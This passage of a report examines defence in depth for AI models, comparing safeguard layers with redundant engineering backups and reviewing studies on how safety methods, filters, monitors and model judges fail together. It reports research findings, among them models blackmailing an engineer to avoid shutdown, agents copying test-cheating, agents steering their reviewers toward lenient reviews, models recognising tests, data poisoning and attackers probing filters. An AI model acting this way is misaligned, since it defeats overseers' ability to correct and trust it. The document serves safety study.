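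An engineer who trusts a second generator will usually be right, which helps explain how overconfidence can develop without carelessness. Years of successful backups teach people that backups work, but in most of those cases only one component had failed. Those successes provide little information about how backups will perform when a flood reaches both generators or a cold morning affects both seals.

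### Other explanations for the confidence

Cost is the most obvious alternative explanation. Redesigning the booster joint would have delayed flights, and protecting old reactors against long blackouts would have been expensive. An organisation that did not want to spend the money had a motive to believe that its backups were good enough. Cost explains why people wanted a reason to carry on, and redundancy was a reason that sounded technical and respectable. The two effects could be separated by comparing equally expensive problems in parts with and without backups. If organisations fixed the parts without backups sooner, the backups probably influenced their decisions independently of cost.

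Politics can have the same effect as cost. A 1957 study for the US government examined the effects of a major reactor disaster. Downer argues that after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, officials treated such disasters as too improbable to need such study. Evacuation plans were designed for small leaks. He also reports that many people at the time believed open discussion of disasters would threaten the future of nuclear power. If so, officials already had a motive to stop studying disasters, and the calculated improbability gave them a justification.

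Weak regulation explains some of the inaction in Japan, where the regulator could not impose new requirements on existing plants. It explains less about the 1990 guideline, because the commission could have written a stricter one for new plants. At Fukushima Daiichi, the main error before the accident seems to have been underestimating the hazard. TEPCO's staff argued about how high a tsunami could be, and the investigations do not show them dismissing the danger because the plant had 13 generators. They may have felt less urgency because of the backups, but that is speculation.

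Hindsight affects all of these cases. After an accident, investigators search the files for statements that relied on the part that failed. Many plants and aircraft that never had an accident probably have similar statements in their files. The problem is smaller where people concluded before the event that the backups could not be relied on, as the NRC did about blackouts and Thiokol's engineers did about the cold. It is greatest for the volcanic ash, which nobody had thought of.

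The documents, especially the 1990 guideline and the Challenger recommendation, therefore give good evidence that people used backups to justify leaving a danger alone. Evidence that the backups caused the confidence has to come mainly from experiments, in which researchers decide who has a backup. The experiments on reduced effort show that a backup can change how carefully someone inspects a circuit board, but they did not test whether it changes what a regulator or a launch manager is willing to approve.

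## Which failure modes AI safety methods share

No known safeguard for AI models is reliable enough to use alone, so developers use several and rely on one to stop what another misses. As with backup generators, how much each extra safeguard helps depends on which failure modes it shares with the others.

### The layers around an AI model

Suppose someone asks an AI model to help make a biological weapon. The first protection is the model's training. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and train it further to refuse such requests. This is part of alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as its developers intend.

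Before release, testers send the model many harmful requests and count how often it complies. Once the model is in use, one filter can check each request before the model receives it, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. Monitoring systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, or across the actions of a model that can use tools such as email. People review the cases these systems flag and can close an account or withdraw the model.

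Tests before release check whether the other layers work but, unlike those layers, do not block anything. A poor test can therefore leave a fault in the training or the filters undiscovered, much as a poor inspection leaves a broken standby generator in place.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers are adopting defence in depth across training, deployment and later monitoring, and illustrates this with a Swiss cheese diagram. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added stronger protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could help someone create a biological weapon.

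The developers describe their approach in similar terms. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists training, evaluation and the safety structures the company builds around its models. Dung and Mai (2025) report in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI names defence in depth as a core principle and that Google DeepMind cites it as a way to prevent misuse.

These statements include no claim that the layers fail independently and no measurement of how often they fail together. Bengio and colleagues say only that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed, which is true of any layers that do not always fail together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities.

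### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai, two philosophers and AI researchers at German universities, examine how much the failure modes of AI safety techniques overlap. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

Their analysis covers seven techniques that work mainly through a model's training or design:

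- Training on human feedback: people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.
- Training on AI feedback: another AI model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that it will learn the intended behaviour without copying the supervisor's mistakes.
- AI debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that persuades a human judge.
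- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, a new model learns from the combined result, and the process repeats.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions, with its uncertainty stated, but does not pursue goals.

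They compare these with seven conditions that could undermine many techniques at once:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance that safety requires.
- Capability jumps: models become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- Early deception: models start pretending to share their developers' aims early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
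- Emergent misalignment: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas.
- Hard judging: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: what a model learns in alignment training leads to harmful behaviour in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Dangerous generalisation |
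|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

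Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, the top three techniques in the table, share almost all their failure modes. The rows for AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are identical, and human feedback differs only because it has no AI rater for the model to collude with. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard way of building models, in which developers train a model on a large body of text and then adjust it. All three techniques fit easily into that process, which makes them cheap but also means they share its weaknesses.

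They also depend on good judgements of the model's work. If a model makes a scientific claim that no rater can check, people cannot reliably reward it for telling the truth. An AI rater may be able to check more, but Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that this works when the rater is much weaker than the model it rates.

Dangerous generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI, which avoids it in theory because it does not rely on alignment training. But a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive to build something else.

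### The case for combining debate with representation engineering

Dung and Mai think that debate and representation engineering could complement each other. A model that learned early in training to deceive might mislead researchers studying its internal activity, but in a debate its opponent would have a reason to expose it. If the debaters colluded, or the judge could not follow them, representation engineering might still work because it does not need a judge. According to the table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that neither technique withstands.

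Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general-purpose model that developers have trained with debate, and it is unclear whether debate fits into the standard training process. The mathematical results in debate's favour also rest on idealised assumptions.

A "no" in the table means that a condition does not undermine the technique, not that the technique solves the problem. Representation engineering has a "no" for collusion because collusion is irrelevant to it. If two debaters colluded, combining debate with representation engineering would be safe only if representation engineering could keep the models safe by itself.

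Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with different failure modes to a more reliable one whose failure modes overlap with those of existing techniques. If the current technique fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a joint failure rate of 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, lowers the joint rate to 2%, even though it fails four times as often as the overlapping technique.

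### How firm the entries are

The entries are the two authors' judgements, based on arguments and published work, and they call the analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. Some of the entries conflict with their text:

- The table clears iterated amplification of deception and collusion, but the text says that it may be prone to both.
- The table gives "unclear" for Scientist AI and capability jumps, while the text calls them a failure mode.
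- Their discussion says that representation engineering is prone only to early deception, but the table and their fuller analysis also mark dangerous generalisation.

The first conflict affects their conclusions most. They call iterated amplification promising partly because the table lists two failure modes for it. If the text is right, it has four, compared with five for human feedback.

The number of shared entries is also a poor measure of how often techniques would fail together. Some conditions are more likely than others, and a "yes" could mean a 5% or a 95% chance of failure. The count depends on how one divides the conditions, since a model that behaves well only during training could fall under either early deception or dangerous generalisation.

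The table is stronger evidence about where to look for overlap. It gives developers who already use human feedback reason to doubt that adding AI feedback will protect them against early deception. The table leaves out monitoring and evaluation, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from the methods it covers.

### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

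Dangerous generalisation is the most widespread failure mode in the table. Experiments in 2026 tested part of it by measuring whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another.

Researchers at Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to email blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behaviour mainly to gaps in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, and the lessons did not carry over well to settings where it had them.

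The first approach was to train directly on similar dilemmas. About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate, broader audit.

Training worked better when Kutasov and colleagues used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This matched the best earlier result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

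OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for training on documents. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices, another on documents about AIs making bad ones, and a third on neither. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In realistic conversations and tasks with tools, the differences mostly disappeared, and on one test the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples.

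The two findings are compatible because the experiments used different documents and different training. OpenAI left out later safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, while Anthropic's researchers combined documents with examples of good conversations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training on documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents.

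Other evidence from 2026 is also mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measured all ten problems. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

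Dung and Mai's "yes" for the techniques that rely on ordinary training therefore looks justified, since a "yes" requires only a non-negligible chance of failure. The experiments also indicate that the risk depends on the training material as well as the technique, and that developers can reduce it. They provide much less evidence about debate or iterated amplification, which they did not test.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, calls the various attempts to shape how models generalise promising but "very correlated with one another". Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details, and then all of these attempts would fail. He estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also thinks developers could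 fail by applying workable methods badly.

### What the layers have in common

The headings that engineers use for shared causes, such as design, support systems and maintenance, have close equivalents in AI.

**The same base model.** A developer may build a model's rater, filter or monitor from the model itself or a close relative. In one case, Kutasov and colleagues chose training examples using a preference model, which scores answers during training. These examples worked even worse than those from their first method. They believe the preference model, which was similar to Claude, also had a poor sense of how an AI should behave in the dilemmas they used.

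Buying a filter from another company may not remove the shared failure modes if both products use the same underlying model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a few models support applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault can spread across all of them.

A model and its monitor could fail together if they were trained on the same data. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model may fall back on what it learned from its initial training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. A monitor trained on the same text could have learned the same expectations of how AIs behave. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt. If someone deliberately planted such documents in the shared data, they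 could affect both the model and its monitor, just as contaminated fuel can stop both a generator and its backup.

The same training can change a model's behaviour and make a test of that behaviour less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The blackmail score alone would therefore have overstated the improvement.

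Many monitors share one source of information, the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. They depend on it as the autopilot and stall warning on flight 447 depended on airspeed data. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. If that trend continues, it could weaken every monitor that relies on written reasoning. Monitors that inspect the model's internal activity would use a different source.

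Shared staff and deadlines could cause several safety methods to fail together. If one team writes the training examples and designs the tests, it may overlook the same situation in both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. If this competition leads a company to fix its release date, testing, work on filters and human review could all get less time. These common causes are plausible but harder to measure than a shared model.

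A reviewer can also depend on the worker it is checking. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI agents that start their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to much less critical reviews. Using a different model as the reviewer would not solve this if the agent still wrote the instructions.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards use partly independent observations, models and authority, which resembles the engineering advice on diversity. For example, a second monitor might use a different base model, read different information and report to people outside the product team. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software and warns that some defects may be hard to see at any stage if AI models write, defend and test a program.

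### Where the engineering analogy holds

Layering can still be worthwhile despite these shared causes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test of seven defences in which failures were positively correlated in every pair the researchers could measure, but combining defences can bring a large benefit despite such correlation.

The model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software shows why. Suppose a condition such as dangerous generalisation has a 20% chance of arising, and each technique fails 1% of the time when the condition is absent. The table compares two possibilities for what happens when it is present, assuming that the techniques otherwise fail independently. The numbers are invented.

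| Techniques in use | All fail, if each fails 50% of the time in the bad condition | All fail, if each fails 90% of the time in the bad condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 14.6% |

In the middle column, each added technique roughly halves the risk, although three fully independent techniques would have lowered it to about 0.13%. In the right-hand column, adding techniques lowers the risk only a little. Dung and Mai's table would show a "yes" for every technique in both cases.

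Two pumps in a nuclear plant can stand in different rooms, but human feedback and AI feedback both adjust the same model, so one round of training can partly undo another. A filter that runs as a separate program is closer to a second pump, because retraining the main model does not alter it.

Past failure rates are also a weaker guide for AI safety methods than for diesel generators, which change slowly enough for analysts to combine 15 years of failures. According to Bengio and colleagues, the ways developers build models and attackers try to misuse them keep changing. A failure rate measured on last year's model may therefore not apply to its successor.

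### Hazards that can search for a gap

The most important difference is that a hostile user can search for weaknesses and try again after each refusal, whereas the tsunami that flooded the basement switchgear at Fukushima Daiichi was not directed at it. Companies expect some of these users to be well organised. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* refers to state-sponsored groups with large teams devoted to getting past safeguards.

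Even independent layers offer less protection against someone searching for a way through. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful request in 100 and, because they are independent, both miss the same request one time in 10,000. That would protect well against requests that arrive at random. But a person who kept making random attempts would have an even chance of getting through after about 6,900, and would need fewer if they learned from each failure. They could then reuse any request that worked.

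The average rate at which layers fail together is the important figure for random hazards, but protection against a determined attacker depends on whether the layers share any gap the attacker can reach. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers can still get past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, although the success rate has been falling.

A capable model could also exploit a shared gap. Christiano argues that a model that wanted developers to deploy it widely would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Training would then reward the model for appearing to behave well, and the model would pass its tests for the same reason. The model's own behaviour would defeat both layers, without any outside event. This could happen with future models, but Christiano does not think that existing AI systems will take over.

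Searching can help the defenders too. AI developers can repeatedly attack their own safeguards before anyone else does, whereas TEPCO could not test its plant with a real tsunami. A failed attack may also alert a monitor, giving the developer a chance to close the attacker's account before they find a way through.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported meeting its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Finding gaps a model might exploit by itself is harder. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations where Claude would choose to take catastrophic action, even though Claude Opus 4.5 did very well on most of its alignment tests.

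## Measured overlap in the errors of AI models

Developers can use one AI model to check another, or let several models vote. Researchers measure how often the models are wrong on the same cases by giving them all the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

### What a correlation costs

Suppose two checkers each miss a share $p$ of harmful cases. The correlation $r$ measures how far their misses coincide, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same cases. The share that both miss is

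$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the estimate for independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap. If each checker misses 10% of cases, 1% of cases get past both when $r$ is 0, and 5.5% do when $r$ is 0.5.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, assuming independence understates joint misses by a factor of 5.5 in the middle column and about 50 in the right-hand column. The beta factor has the same effect on very reliable pumps. When misses are rare, $r$ is roughly the share of one checker's misses that the other also makes.

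Some studies instead measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This matters for voting, because two different wrong answers at least reveal a disagreement. However, it cannot replace $r$, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. A filter that can only allow or block requests can miss a harmful one only by allowing it, so $r$ is more useful for filters.

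### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%.

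Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

A shared developer explained only part of the overlap. On HELM, two models from the same developer agreed in their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different developers. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, compared with 7 for a shared developer and 8 for a shared base architecture.

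Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Even models that err independently can share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this across 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often the pair's wrong answers to each question would coincide. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than expected and 1 means the most possible, the average pair scored about 0.14.

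This correction helps explain the overlap, but it does not make a majority vote any safer, because the vote will still return a plausible wrong answer if every model gives it.

### Judges that share the mistakes they are judging

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when a model grades others that make similar mistakes. They first needed a measure of similarity that did not treat two models as alike just because both were usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time already agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts this kind of expected agreement:

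$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they agree completely. CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every answer, so it also reflects how close a model came to choosing a different option.

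Nine models then graded the written answers of 39 models to questions from a difficult general-knowledge test. The judges had no answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

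Much of this effect could arise because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct, and similar models are more likely to give that answer. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer.

Similarity also matters when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalisation, one of the techniques in Dung and Mai's table, with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The stronger model generally improved more on tasks where its mistakes differed from those of its weaker supervisor. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after they adjusted for the gap in accuracy.

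### How many independent judges a panel contains

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and follow the majority. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent judges would give as much information as a panel of $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{r}$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{r}}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

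$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel, although identifying that judge requires an answer key.

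Some of the items were ambiguous, so a model's disagreement with most annotators may reflect a different interpretation of the sentence rather than an error. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. The table combines these results with Kohli's. RewardBench is a general test of such choices, while PKU-SafeRLHF comes from research on training models to be safe.

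| Judges | Task | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven developers (Kohli) | Sentence comparison | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same nine | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 |

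The three leading models were more accurate than the small ones, but their errors were also more correlated, even though they came from three different companies. On RewardBench, each was right 91% to 93% of the time and their majority vote was right 93% of the time, so voting added very little.

Using models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors in either study. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' data, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between leading and small models was only 0.07. Combining six leading models with five small ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly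 less often than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok.

A low number of effective judges can warn that a panel's errors overlap, but raising the number does not always make the panel more accurate. In a test Hossain and colleagues built around judges with a shared bias, the number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while more of the majority decisions became wrong. The number rose because the errors were concentrated in one group of judges, which lowered the average correlation across the whole panel.

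People make correlated mistakes too. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones, about twice the estimate for the nine models. This comparison may be biased in the humans' favor, because the answers counted as correct came from the same pool of annotators.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. In earlier research, the correlation for human forecasters typically ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, but they were answering different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

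### Whether overlap is increasing

More capable models tend to share more of their errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in the same group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions seemed to explain little of the trend, and changing the model architecture did not clearly prevent it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

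A higher error correlation does not necessarily mean more joint errors, because better models make fewer errors. In Hossain and colleagues' RewardBench results, the five small models, each with one prompt, were wrong about 34% of the time and had an error correlation of 0.20. The two-checker formula gives a joint error rate of about 16%. For GPT, Claude and Grok, with an error rate of about 8% and a correlation of 0.56, it gives about 5%. Two leading models are therefore the safer pair, but their joint error rate is still well above the 0.6% expected if their errors were independent.

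Comparing models of different ability at one time is also not the same as following errors over several years. The studies that do follow models over time mostly measure how similar their writing is:

- *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that different companies' models gave increasingly similar answers to creative tasks over three years.
- *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that one-word answers generally became more conventional with each release, but the newest Claude models reversed this trend.
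- *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that models' answers moved about 10% closer in meaning between 2024 and 2026, while many features of their wording grew further apart.

These trends are weak evidence about errors. Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose answers differed most in meaning shared about as many failures as pairs whose answers differed least. A measure based on how well a compression program could use patterns common to both models' text tracked shared failure better. Shared failure was about half as high among the pairs it rated most different as among those it rated most alike.

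### Cheating that spreads between agents

In all these studies, the models worked separately, so any overlap in their errors came from shared causes or from tasks that were hard for all of them. When AI agents work as a team, one agent's failure can also cause another's, which is a cascade rather than a common-cause failure.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules prohibited bypassing tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

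In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Part of this difference could come from the problems, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its neighbours to cheat too.

Other experiments avoid this difficulty because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. Among agents based on GPT-5.6-luna, 44% cheated when the team's shared record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% cheated when it contained one. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%. This is strong evidence that seeing a cheat caused more cheating, at least in these models.

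Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In an experiment with one cheater and no labels on the submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

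The effect also had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

Tests of each agent alone could badly understate the risk in a team of agents that check one another. GPT-5.6-luna cheated only 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop cheating from spreading.

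### From quiz questions to safety filters

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from questions with a known answer. A model may get a chemistry question wrong because it lacks the knowledge, whereas a safety monitor may miss a harmful request because the user has disguised it. These questions also cannot test conditions such as early deception or collusion, in which a model might hide what it knows.

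PKU-SafeRLHF partly fills this gap because it concerns judgements about safety. GPT, Claude and Grok were right about 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The two-checker formula implies that any two models would be wrong together on about 21% of cases, compared with 8% if they were independent. But people often disagree about such judgements, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable differences from the human labels.

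A filter matters most for the harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a filter also catches 900. If their errors were independent, about 10 requests would get past both. If the filter caught only 30 of the 100 that the model answered, 70 would get through, even though the filter caught 90% overall.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) states in its title that this kind of overlap is common. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors that read a model's internal activity with the model's own refusals. It holds the false-alarm rate equal so that a monitor can't look better just by flagging more of everything. The overlap matters as well as the total number of cases caught, because a monitor that is no better than the model could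 still be useful if it caught different cases.

The benefit of an extra check depends on what it looks for. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a filter that can classify the same prompt in several ways. Adding a check for attempts to bypass safeguards improved its average score by only 0.2 points, apparently because the basic safety check already flagged most of them. Adding a check for particular kinds of harm improved the score by 3 to 4 points on two benchmarks, because it caught unsafe prompts that the basic check missed.

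### Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more direct comparisons of filters for a deployed model. It tests two kinds of filter for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: classifiers, which are separate language models that read the conversation, and probes, which are much simpler calculations on the internal activity of the model they protect.

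One comparison used about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain harmful information, with every filter set to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. The scores of the probe and a small classifier were less correlated than the scores of two classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more harmful exchanges than combining the two classifiers, although a probe takes almost no computation to run.

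This is good evidence that diversity helped, because the extra protection came from a different source of information, not a model that uses more compute. The filters were trained on similar data, so different inputs can apparently help even when the training is much the same. The measured advantage may be slightly too large, because Cunningham and colleagues chose each filter's weight using the test data. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier, so this probably made little difference. The correlation they report is between the filters' scores on all the exchanges, whereas the two-checker formula uses the correlation between the filters' misses.

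In the production version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to the classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores. This saves a great deal of computing, but the classifier cannot correct the probe's miss if the probe's score is too low to trigger the second check. The filters are therefore less redundant than they would be if both ran on every exchange.

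### Tests that a model recognises

Testing before release works only if a model behaves in the tests as it would in real use. If the model recognises when it is being tested and behaves better then, several tests could give falsely reassuring results at once.

Suppose a developer uses three independent tests, each of which misses 10% of unsafe models. Together, the tests would miss 0.1% of them. If 5% of unsafe models recognised all three tests and behaved well in them, the joint miss rate would rise to about 5.1%. Adding more tests that those models could recognise would never bring the rate below 5%.

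Developers have reported that models sometimes recognise tests. Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos 5 describes "significant" rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded. It adds that the model does not always put this awareness into words, so a monitor that reads only its written reasoning would miss some cases. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did.

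*Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, researchers found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview was considering whether it might be in a test. The model also mentioned this possibility about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 had, which Anthropic attributed mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

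These figures show that models' ability to recognise tests is a possible common cause of failure for behavioural tests. They do not measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and a model that does so would not necessarily behave badly outside it. Filters and monitors that operate during real use would be less exposed to this problem because they can act on what the model does after release.

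### Joint miss rates for complete sets of safeguards

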